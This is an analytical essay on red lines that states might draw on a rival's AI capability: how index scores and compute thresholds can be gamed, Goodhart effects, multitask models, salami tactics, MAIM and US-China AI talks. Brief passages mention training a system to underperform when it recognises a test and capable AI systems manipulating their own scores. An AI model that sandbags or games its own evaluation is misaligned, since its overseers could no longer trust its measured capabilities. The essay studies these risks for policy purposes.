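# Single-metric red lines on AI capability and how rivals can game them

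## What a red line on AI capability is, and three ways around it

In international politics, a red line is a stated limit on a rival's conduct or capability, together with a threat to respond if the rival crosses it. Governments have mostly drawn red lines around territory and weapons, such as a border that foreign troops must not cross or a nuclear test that a country must not carry out. A red line on AI capability is a newer idea. If a government believes that a rival's AI systems will soon give the rival a decisive advantage in war or cyber operations, it may threaten sanctions, sabotage or force to prevent this. It then has to tell the rival what level of AI capability would trigger the response.

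The simplest way to set a red line on AI capability is to use a number. Researchers test AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and some organisations combine the scores from many benchmarks into an index, a single value that represents general ability. A state could announce that it will act once any of its rival's systems passes a certain value on such an index, called the threshold. This is a single-metric red line, because whether the rival has crossed it depends on one metric alone. The metric is only a proxy for the target capability, which is what the state actually fears, perhaps a system's ability to shut down its power grid.

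Few authors have written about single-metric lines for AI. Most of the theory comes from work on nuclear programmes and territorial crises, and applying it to AI scores requires inference, though in places fairly little.

### The assurance inside the threat

A threat gives a rival a reason to stop only if stopping lets it avoid the threatened action. A threat to act if the rival passes a certain point therefore also implies, usually without saying so, that there will be no action if the rival stays short of it.

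A red line's power to deter depends heavily on the unspoken assurance that a rival who stops short will be left alone. Suppose state A draws a line against state B. Crossing it would gain B an amount *g*, and A's response would cause B a loss of *c*. B puts the chance that A responds to a crossing at *p*, and the chance that A responds even if B stops short at *q*. Stopping is the better choice for B when (*p* − *q*) × *c* is greater than *g*. Let *g* be 3, *c* be 10 and *p* be 0.8. If B trusts the assurance and puts *q* at 0.1, the left side is 7 and B stops. If B suspects that A will probably respond anyway and puts *q* at 0.6, the left side is 2 and B does better by crossing, even though the threat is just as credible as before.

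So A needs the assurance, but it covers everything short of the line, including things A never meant to permit. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), a foreign-policy think tank, found this problem in American statements about Iran's nuclear programme. US officials had singled out uranium enrichment above 90 percent as a decisive sign that Iran was going for a bomb, without naming other signs. In Carnegie's reading, this gave the impression that Washington would in practice tolerate warhead design and even production, as well as breaches of international inspection rules, though no official had promised to.

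This is why a line's exact wording matters. A could try to withdraw the unwanted part of the assurance by adding that it may also respond to other worrying activities. But if it names those activities, the line no longer rests on a single metric, and if it leaves them vague, it raises *q* and gives B less reason to respect the number.

Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, blamed part of the trouble on a preference for tangible indicators. He saw the same preference in Cold War arguments over loopholes in arms treaties, which paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union was trying to achieve. An index score is highly tangible, but it doesn't show what B wants. But Lebovic's point also implies that a loophole matters only if the rival has some use for it.

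### One index, one threshold

In a hypothetical case, state A announces that it will act if any system in state B scores above 80 on a general capability index. The index runs from 0 to 100 and averages ten benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. B's best system scores 76.

The score depends on the system, the version of the tests it takes, and the harness, which is the software and settings used to run the tests, including the time limit, the available tools and the number of attempts. A first reads a score above 80 off the index, then infers from it that B has, or nearly has, the target capability. B can get around the line at either step, or by working on something that doesn't affect the score.

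B can advance on abilities that the index omits. If none of the ten benchmarks tests the ability to break into a computer network, B can spend the next year training its systems to do that. If the training succeeds without affecting mathematics or programming, the score stays at 76 while B gets closer to the ability A fears. This is substitution, in which B moves its effort from an activity the red line restricts to an unrestricted one that serves the same end. B has not lied or broken any stated rule. But if better intrusion skills come only with better general ability, the index will rise too, and B will still approach the red line.

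B can also influence how the test is chosen or run, so that the reported score stays under the threshold even if the system is already over it. B might enter a weaker system and keep the strong one in a closed laboratory, insist on a harness without tools, or train the system to do badly when it recognises the test. If testing without tools lowers the score by six points, a system whose true score is 84 is reported at 78. B can also lobby openly, years in advance, over which benchmarks go into the index.

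B can also dispute what the score means. Suppose everyone agrees that a system in B scored 82. B can say that the test questions had leaked into the training data, so the system was reciting answers, or that the score has a three-point margin of error. It can also accept the score but deny that skill at mathematics has anything to do with shutting down power grids. A must then decide whether to act on a disputed finding when its allies have heard both accounts.

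The Iranian case centred on an argument of this last type. Hymans and Gratias compared President Obama's red line, "no Iranian nuclear weapon", with Prime Minister Netanyahu's, "no Iranian nuclear weapons capability". They argued that Netanyahu's line assumed, without saying so, that a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium is essentially equivalent to a bomb. The significant quantity, a measured amount of material, corresponds to the index score, and the bomb corresponds to the target capability. Even two governments on the same side of the dispute could not agree on how far the material stood for the bomb, and a rival would have had more reason to disagree.

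### Four weaknesses in red lines

International relations scholars have already named the kinds of gap that B is using. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which one state tries to make gains by fait accompli, taking something outright and leaving the other to accept the loss or escalate. The other state sets red lines to deter it, and the first looks for gaps in those lines so that it can "advance without attacking". Much of the earlier literature had instead described crises as tests of resolve, in which each side tries to convince the other that it is willing to fight. Altman found four weaknesses that make a red line especially vulnerable, and later applied them to nuclear programmes with the political scientist Nicholas Miller.

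Arbitrariness is the lack of any natural break at the point where the line falls. Little separates a score of 80 from a score of 79 or 81, so B can edge across and ask whether A really means to start a conflict over one point. (A round number may have some pull of its own, simply because everyone can see it.)

Imprecision is doubt about which acts the line forbids. A numerical threshold removes that doubt only if A has also fixed the version of the tests, the harness and the number of attempts. The wording around the number must be precise too. For example, "any system in state B" may or may not include one that B's engineers train in a rented data centre abroad. Rented computing is a current issue in US export policy. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department took steps against Chinese access to advanced chips through overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi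 agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

A red line is incomplete if it leaves open another route to the same gain. For example, if a state polices reactors and fuel reprocessing but neglects uranium enrichment, a rival could still pursue a nuclear bomb by enriching uranium.

Unverifiability means that the state drawing the line cannot detect a crossing or cannot prove one to others. For example, A may learn of B's hidden system from a spy but be unable to show the evidence.

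Altman's two case studies are the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, so applying the weaknesses he identifies to an AI index is an inference, though a fairly straightforward one. B exploits incompleteness when it advances outside the index. If it tampers with the test, it relies mainly on unverifiability, and also on imprecision if A didn't specify the harness. If it contests the meaning of a score, it exploits arbitrariness, because A cannot explain what changes at 80, and also imprecision if the two sides never agreed on what counts as a valid result. A numerical threshold shows whether a given score is over the line, but it leaves most of the other doubts in place.

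Territorial disputes offer decent evidence that rivals look for such gaps. Altman collected every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a grey area, either an ambiguous border or an island between two states. He also found that states gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by coercing another state into ceding it. The evidence that gaps cause the challenges is weaker, because the two-thirds figure does not by itself give the rate at which states exploit the grey areas open to them. A state may also cross a badly drawn line for reasons unrelated to how it was drawn.

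AI probably puts A in a worse position than land does, because everyone can see troops on an island, while a finished AI system can sit on a server with no outward sign. The system still resembles a fait accompli, because once B has trained it, A must use its threat to undo something instead of preventing it.

### MAIM

The best-known proposal that needs red lines is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* set it out in March 2025, written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. The paper argues that a state that sees a rival bidding for AI dominance will sabotage the project before it succeeds, using covert cyberattacks to spoil training or, in the extreme case, physical strikes on data centres. It also argues that because every major power can do this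 to every other, each has reason to hold back, much as nuclear powers do for fear of retaliation. For the threat to deter, rivals must know roughly which projects would provoke an attack. The proposal does not depend on a single index score, and where its lines should fall is disputed, but a published threshold would be one way to tell rivals when sabotage becomes likely.

### What the United States and China have agreed

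The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have started to talk about AI but have so far set no limits on each other's capability. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI is "super intelligence") and a channel for discussing serious incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judged that the arrangements would not restrain either country's AI development and had no means of enforcement or verification. She classed them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce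 secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, rather than arms control.

Expectations for the November round were modest. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that the dialogue would include sharing testing methods, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two governments agreed on how to run a test, they would settle part of what the index in the example leaves open, but would still be far from agreeing on a threshold.

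Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would draw them up. Press coverage to the end of November does not appear to describe a separate session of the dialogue.

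Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This limit on conduct already has two of Altman's weaknesses, since it is imprecise and, for now, unverifiable. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and they had yet to decide which operations count as major.

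The only threshold the two governments are discussing seems to be one for reporting serious incidents. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA before the November meeting that each government would first need to make its own companies report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggested an AI agent breaking into websites in either country as a likely trigger. Public accounts of the September and November meetings include no index score or other measure of capability that one side would hold the other to. It is unclear whether any other state has published such a threshold for a rival.

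## The case that a single metric will be gamed

There is no real case to go by, so the argument that B would game a single-metric red line has to draw on other fields. Economists and statisticians have studied what happens to a number once people act on it, and scholars of international relations have studied how states build up power through gains too small to fight over.

The argument usually starts with a remark the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his warning that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Suppose a central bank limits the growth of bank deposits because deposits and prices have risen together in the past. Banks and their customers can then lend and borrow in ways that don't count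 as deposits, and prices may keep rising while deposits stay within the limit. Goodhart's law, the general version of his remark, is that a metric tends to lose its link with what it stood for once people act on it as a target or a limit.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell stated a parallel law about social statistics, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that he arguably did so first. Campbell wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor." School testing offers an example of both. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, corrupted the scores by passing test answers to her students to improve her own performance rating, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Opponents of paying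 teachers by test scores worried more about the effect on teaching, because they expected teachers to give up on curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills in the test.

For A, a false score from B is the equivalent of the Greenville teacher, and a change in B's research is the equivalent of the drilling. A's red line gives B a new reason to want a system that is brilliant at breaking into networks but mediocre at mathematics.

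### Four ways the link can break

Goodhart's remark does not explain why the regularity collapses, but Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their set-up, a regulator cannot observe what it cares about, so it watches a metric and permits only outcomes where the metric is above a threshold. A is in the same position, except that it tolerates only systems that score 80 or less.

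Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A system can score below 80 because it is weak, or because it is strong but was unlucky on the test. The systems that A tolerates will therefore be somewhat stronger, on average, than their scores suggest. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of three points, a system whose true level is 82 will score below 80 about one time in four, even if nobody cheats.

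Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it may also be the easiest to beat, because a regulator that knows the size of the error can allow for it. A could lower its threshold to 77, and the 82-point system would then score below it only about one time in twenty. But if the true level of B's present system is 76, it would score above the new threshold more than a third of the time, and A would be threatening B over a system it had meant to allow.

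Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that held for ordinary cases fails for unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was designed for. A would have chosen 80 by studying how intrusion skill rose with the score in existing systems. The developers of those systems wanted the highest score they could get. A system that B builds to be good at intrusion while staying under 80 is unlike any of them, so the old data predict its intrusion skill poorly. Like the wind gauge, the index can also read too low. If several of the ten benchmarks are already close to their maximum, the index will rise more slowly than ability does.

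This makes extremal Goodhart harder to correct than noise. *Embedded Agency* compares it to extrapolating beyond the data and notes that the change can be sharp, which makes it hard to anticipate.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the metric without changing what it stood for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training AI systems hard against an imperfect measure of quality, gives an example. Long answers may tend to be good because informative answers are both long and good. If the measure rewards length, training against it produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, mathematics and intrusion skill may have risen together because the same large training runs improved both. If B removes mathematics from its training data to lower the index, the score may fall without any change in intrusion skill. B could do this in good faith if it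 believed that A objected to the score itself.

These three mechanisms can all occur without a strategic opponent. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own aims, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that such a party can exploit the other three. B could exploit noise by taking the test four times and reporting only the lowest result. If the errors are independent, this raises the 82-point system's chance of a reported score below 80 from a quarter to more than two-thirds. B could also search for the unusual systems on which the index misleads, or cut the mathematics training knowing that A cares about something else.

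Manheim and Garrabrant also distinguish between opponents by the source of their motive. Some already have their own goal, see which metric the regulator uses and plan around it, as B would if it read the list of ten benchmarks and chose research projects that the list didn't cover. In other cases, which they call cobra effects, the regulator creates the motive. The name comes from a story (perhaps untrue) that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward. A's threat can work the same way. A wants B to be unable to shut down A's power grid, but the threat gives B a reason to want a score under 80.

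Better relations between A and B would remove only part of the problem, since noise, unusual systems and mistaken compliance would remain. Hostility could make the problem far worse. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the metric, and a government with thousands of engineers and a national-security motive can apply a great deal.

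The AI system might also manipulate its own score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect this from the models it studied because they were too weak, but it warned that more capable models might do it and that the trends it measured could then no longer hold. Such a system could mislead B as well as A.

### Where B moves its effort

The four mechanisms explain how the score can diverge from the target capability, but not whether B would do better by moving its effort out of the index. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model helps answer that question. Economists had usually studied an employer who pays a worker for a single task. In the multitask model, the worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying for a measured task makes the worker try harder at it, but also draws attention away from the other tasks.

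They used this to explain why homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and a bonus would be easy to write into the contract. The homeowner cannot measure the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would draw effort away from both. If the unmeasured part of the job is essential, and the builder must divide their attention between it and speed, the best contract in the model is a flat fee with no bonus.

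The result depends on how the tasks interact. Let *v*₁ be what the employer gains from a little more of the measured task, and *v*₂ the gain from a little more of the unmeasured one. When the worker does some of both, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to *v*₁ − *v*₂ × (*k*₁₂/*k*₂₂). Here *k*₂₂ is how fast the cost of extra work on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it, and *k*₁₂ is how fast that same cost rises as the worker does more of the measured task. If *k*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and the employer should reward the measured task less. If it is negative, they are complements, and the employer should reward the measured task more, because effort on one task makes the other easier.

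A red line discourages a measured activity instead of rewarding it, but the same interaction decides what happens to the unmeasured one. The following small version is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. B chooses an amount of effort *x* on abilities in the index, such as mathematics and programming, and an amount *y* on abilities outside it, such as intrusion. It picks the values that maximise

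*x* + *y* − (*x*² + *y*²)/2 − *gxy*.

The first two terms are what B gains from each type of ability. The squared terms are costs, which rise faster as B does more. The last term is the interaction between the two abilities, with *g* corresponding to *k*₁₂. (This is not the *g* in the earlier inequality, which stood for the gain from crossing a line.) A positive *g* means the two efforts compete, perhaps for the same engineers and computers. A negative *g* means progress on one makes the other easier.

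With no red line, B increases each effort until a little more would bring no net gain. This gives *x* = 1 − *gy* and *y* = 1 − *gx*, so both equal 1/(1 + *g*). Suppose A's red line caps *x* at 45 percent of that level. B can still choose *y*, and sets it to 1 − *gx* with *x* at the capped value.

| | Substitutes (*g* = 0.5) | Independent (*g* = 0) | Complements (*g* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* with no line | 0.67 each | 1 each | 2 each |
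| *x* at the cap | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| *y* under the cap | 0.85 | 1 | 1.45 |
| Total with no line | 1.33 | 2 | 4 |
| Total under the cap | 1.15 | 1.45 | 2.35 |
| Change in total | −14% | −28% | −41% |

When the two are substitutes, B responds to the cap by putting more effort into intrusion, and *y* rises from 0.67 to 0.85. The total still falls, because the extra intrusion work makes up for only half of what B loses on the index. When *g* is zero, B leaves its intrusion effort unchanged. When the two are complements, *y* falls from 2 to 1.45 even though nobody is measuring it, because B has lost the progress in programming and mathematics that made intrusion work easier.

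B therefore games the cap by substitution only if *g* is positive, in which case it moves effort out of the index. If *g* is negative, a cap on the index also restrains what lies outside it. In this illustration the total falls by 27.5 × (1 − *g*) percent, so as *g* approaches 1 the total barely falls and the cap does little more than move B's effort out of the index.

But A may not care about the total. In the substitutes case, intrusion effort rises by more than a quarter, so the line leaves A worse off if A fears only attacks on its power grid. If A fears a unit of *y* as much as *w* units of *x*, the line helps A only if *w* × *g* is less than 1. With *g* at 0.5, the line hurts A if it fears intrusion more than twice as much as the abilities in the index. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the same cut-off if the *v*s stand for harms to A instead of gains.

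Nobody knows the value of *g* for real AI systems. Evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together suggests they are complements, but that evidence comes from developers who had little reason to separate them. B would have a reason, and it could pay to learn how to train intrusion skill separately. That would raise *g*, so a line that worked well in its first year might work badly by its fifth.

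### Gaming without a court

Some of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results assume that courts enforce contracts perfectly. A homeowner and a builder who disagree about whether the work finished on time can ask a judge, whose ruling binds them both. No court can settle what a score of 80 means for A and B, so if they disagree about the harness or the version of the tests, each can keep its own interpretation, and A can fall back only on its threat.

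An employer also has remedies besides pay. It can assign the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks does not draw effort away from the others. It can also forbid outside work on company time, a kind of restriction that Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a replacement for incentives when performance is hard to measure. A cannot reorganise B's laboratories, but it can try to restrict inputs such as chips. For that, it needs B's suppliers to cooperate or a way to force them.

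Another difference is that gains below the line can change the balance between the two sides. A state that improves its cyber weapons becomes better able to defy its rival, while a builder who cuts corners gains no such advantage over the homeowner. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled this problem for territory. In each period one state takes some land, and the other either accepts the loss or fights a costly war. Each side's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous period, so every concession weakens the state that makes it.

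In Fearon's model, the first state can often take the land in slices, each too small to be worth a war, which political scientists call salami tactics. In the simplest case, each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and the size of a slice is the defender's cost of war multiplied by (1 − δ)², where δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. If a war would cost the defender as much as all the land yields in one period, and δ is 0.9, each slice is 1 percent of the land. A defender that starts with half the land would lose all of it in about fifty rounds without ever preferring to fight.

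Progress outside the index could work similarly. If B's intrusion skill improved for a few months while its score stayed at 76, that would hardly justify an attack on its data centres. But each improvement may help B protect those data centres or retaliate against A. In the earlier inequality, this lowers both the chance that A responds to a crossing and the damage its response would do. By the time B's score approaches 80, A's threat may no longer be strong enough to stop B.

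Fearon's model also shows why B benefits from delay. A state that fights at once faces the old odds, but if it waits a period the odds are worse, because its rival has had time to turn the new land into military strength. B could therefore gain from a long argument over what a score means, even if it eventually lost.

In the model, slicing does not always succeed. States resist more stubbornly when power is at stake. With the numbers above, a slice would be ten times larger if the land had no military value. When extra land does little to improve a state's chance of winning, the slicing tends to stop at a fairly even division. War can break out when a small gain would sharply increase a state's power, for instance by putting its army across a river, because that state cannot credibly promise not to use its new advantage. If A believes that some AI capability would give B a similar jump in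 power, A may strike before B acquires it, regardless of the index. Fearon also assumed that each state can see what the other has taken, but A may not notice B's progress on intrusion and so may never decide whether to accept it.

### What the number leaves out

A could go wrong by paying too much attention to the score, even if B did nothing to the test. Lebovic makes this broader point in his criticism of tangible indicators. American analysts in the Cold War argued for years about megatons and throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry. In Lebovic's account, the arguments ended when Moscow accepted on-site inspections in 1987 and negotiated cuts in its strategic missiles, which persuaded both hawks and doves that a Soviet attack was unlikely. The old metrics had lost their meaning even though the structure of the Soviet nuclear force had not changed significantly.

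Lebovic found the same habit in the dispute over Iran. Governments concentrated on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent, but he considered a larger stock no more dangerous than extra centrifuge capacity for making low-enriched uranium, which could eventually supply a whole arsenal. He also observed that Japan and South Korea had more developed nuclear infrastructure than Iran but caused much less alarm, because other governments did not suspect their motives.

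A could make the same mistake if it tracked B's score from 76 to 77 and paid little attention to who B was recruiting. But Lebovic's criticism applies to almost any limit on capability, including one with several metrics. He also concedes that intentions are hard to discern, can change, and are a poor basis for security policy. A cannot threaten B over B's intentions unless it can point to something B has done.

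A more practical test is whether B can get what A fears without crossing the line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that wants states to forestall advanced AI development altogether, lists seven conditions for deterrence and applies them to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The first is that a rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. The others are that the state drawing the line can monitor it and communicate it clearly, that its capability and will to respond are credible, that the threatened penalty exceeds what the rival would gain, and that the rival responds to incentives.

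A published threshold of 80 is easy to communicate, but if B can build a system that scores 76 and can shut down A's power grid, the line fails the first condition. A more credible threat or a better-run test would not fix that.

MIRI assessed lines such as fully automated AI research and did not discuss an index, but its observations about AI progress still bear on the index, and some of them count against gaming by substitution. MIRI argued that frontier abilities advance broadly, so a model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody was aiming at that. In effect, MIRI treats the abilities as complements. But it also noted that developers can add a good deal of capability after the main training run, through further training or through software that lets a model act as an agent. A system that scored 76 when tested may be considerably stronger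 six months later. MIRI also expected salami tactics, since it is hard to justify saying that any one small step crossed the line. It concluded that states should draw their lines earlier, around advanced chip manufacture or large concentrations of computing power, which are more practical to monitor.

### A direction without a size

Goodhart's law predicts that the link between a metric and its target will weaken, but not by how much. If the link starts out strong and a rival can weaken it only slightly, the metric would still restrain that rival even when gamed.

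El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, made this difference precise by distinguishing a weak version of the law, in which pushing a metric too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of gaps between the goal and the metric, meaning how common very large gaps are. For A, a large gap would be a system with a modest score and a devastating ability to attack networks. If such systems are possible and B can find them by searching, the index could be worse than useless. If no system is more than a few points stronger than its score suggests, B gains little from the search. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, as its title indicates.

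*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cites work by Karwowski and colleagues that measured how much one machine-learning system suffered from Goodhart's law. No comparable measurement seems to exist for a limit that one state sets on another, and a result from a single laboratory system would not transfer easily to a government with spies and lobbyists.

In the worked illustration, the total falls in all three cases, including the one in which B moves effort out of the index. B's payoff also falls, by about 8 percent when the two efforts are substitutes, so B is worse off than it would be without the line even if it evades the line as well as it can. A real country in B's position would also have to give up whatever it wanted from the capped abilities. For example, a country that holds back its mathematics and programming systems may lose commercially valuable products.

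Lebovic concedes a related point about arms control. Negotiators need not close every loophole, he writes, because even a small chance of detection can be enough if the monitored state dislikes risk or values the agreement highly. Detection is more likely when a permitted programme and a forbidden one depend on each other, since work on the forbidden one can then show up as irregularities in the permitted one. Similarly, if intrusion skill and general ability are complements, a secret intrusion programme would tend to raise B's published score on the index.

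But B also has more reason to cross the line openly when the efforts are complements, because it can't make up for the cap elsewhere. In the illustration, the cap reduces B's payoff by about 23 percent in this case, compared with 8 percent when the efforts are substitutes. A therefore needs a more credible or more damaging threat to make B respect the line.

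## The case for one simple line that everyone can read

A line that B can partly evade may still be the best one available to A. A could instead draw the line at the target capability itself, announcing that it will act once any system in B can shut down A's power grid. That line would be accurate, but B could not tell in advance which of its systems A would count, and A might not know either. People who defend a single number accept a less accurate line in return for one that both sides can read.

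### Limits that both sides can see

The theory behind this comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. The main advantage of these choices was that each person expected the other to think of them too.

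Schelling argued that hostile governments can set limits in a similar way without negotiating openly, which he called tacit bargaining. One of his examples was poison gas, which the armies in Europe did not use against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. "No gas" was simple enough for both sides to settle on without talking. More detailed rules were possible, such as allowing gas only against soldiers or only for the defending side, and some might have made military sense, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind.

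Schelling was writing about war, so applying his argument to AI is an inference. The earlier inequality, in which B stops short of a line if (*p* − *q*) × *c* is greater than *g*, shows how the argument could apply. Here *g* is still 3 and *c* is still 10. If the line is accurate but nobody can read it, B may put *p*, the chance that A responds to a crossing, at 0.6, because A could miss one. B may put *q*, the chance that A responds even if B stops, at 0.4, because A could mistakenly see a crossing. The left side is then 2, which is less than *g*, so B crosses the line and takes the full gain of 3.

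With a crude but clear line, *p* and *q* might be 0.8 and 0.1, as in the earlier example, and B stops. Suppose B can still get a third of the gain by working around the line. B then gets 1 instead of 3, and crossing openly would add only 2, so B has less reason to cross than before. In this invented case, A does better with the crude line, even though B can partly work around it.

Schelling also gave a reason to doubt numerical lines. He thought tacit limits hold best where they mark a difference in kind, such as between some gas and none, because a difference in degree offers no obvious place to stop. Altman called this weakness arbitrariness.

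The line also has to be worth having even if B can partly evade it. No defender of a single number seems to have set out a full test for this, but we can piece one together from arguments about limits on computing. The line is good enough if B would lose more than it gained by evading it, or if the threshold is so far below the danger that B could partly evade it and still not have the target capability.

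### Training compute as the number

The leading candidate for such a line is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is an input metric, so it measures what goes into a system rather than what the system can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about a thousand A100s a year.

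The European Union's AI Act already uses that figure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that the presumption is in force. The EU is regulating companies that sell in its market, not threatening a rival state, so the presumption isn't a red line. A company can escape it by showing that its model does not pose systemic risk.

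Heim and Koessler gave several reasons for preferring compute to other metrics. Researchers have found that larger training runs reliably reduce a model's prediction errors, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Compute is easy to calculate, and the firms that supply it can confirm how much a developer used without seeing the model or its data. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, which could make it possible to prevent a system rather than undo it, whereas they can't run a benchmark until the system exists.

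Their argument about evasion bears most directly on the defenders' test. A developer may be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker. But if it cuts training compute and keeps the same methods, the model gets worse, so B would lose some of the capability it wanted by evading the line this way. Compute also contributes to every ability a model has, so B gains nothing by moving effort from mathematics to intrusion, whereas it could under the multitask model.

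But sources disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent and developers repeat it many times. A recital in the AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler noted that no standard way to measure compute existed, and thought the details unimportant while the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That may be true for a regulator deciding which models to examine, but if the penalty is sabotage, a dispute over a factor of two could matter a great deal.

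A and B are also unlikely to settle on the same threshold without talking. If they had to guess, both would think of 10²⁵ before 3.7 × 10²⁵, so a power of ten is something of a focal point, like Grand Central Station. But 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ are powers of ten too, and specialists have not converged on a number either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists treaty proposals with thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ in four proposals for an outright ban on larger runs. The EU's choice may help, because a figure already in law is easier for everyone to think of.

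### MIRI's thresholds

The most detailed proposal for a compute limit between states is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also ban further training of more than 10²³ FLOP on models that existed when it began.

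Scher and colleagues would rather have limited what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They also argued that numerical caps prevent disputes over interpretation, and cited the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

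The draft relies on the safety margin in the defenders' test. Its ban starts below the level of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues did not expect models below the limit to be dangerous with the methods of the time, but they wanted a margin in case those methods improved.

However, a lower threshold is cheaper to evade. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimated that the hardware needed to evade a limit using only clusters too small to require registration would cost $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. Lowering the line therefore makes one of the test's two conditions easier to meet and the other harder, because A gets a wider margin but almost any state could afford to evade the limit. B gains less from a secret run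 at 10²⁴ than from one at 10²⁶, though, so the low line could still pass if the margin is wide enough.

### Moving the line back to chips and factories

MIRI came to prefer earlier lines through its criticism of MAIM, the proposal for deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks had suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI objected that this was about the last point at which a state could react, because the step from permitted work to a decisive advantage might be very short. It also objected that the plan was circular. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage was supposed to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state can't make a useful threat until it can detect a crossing, and it would need the inspections to do that.

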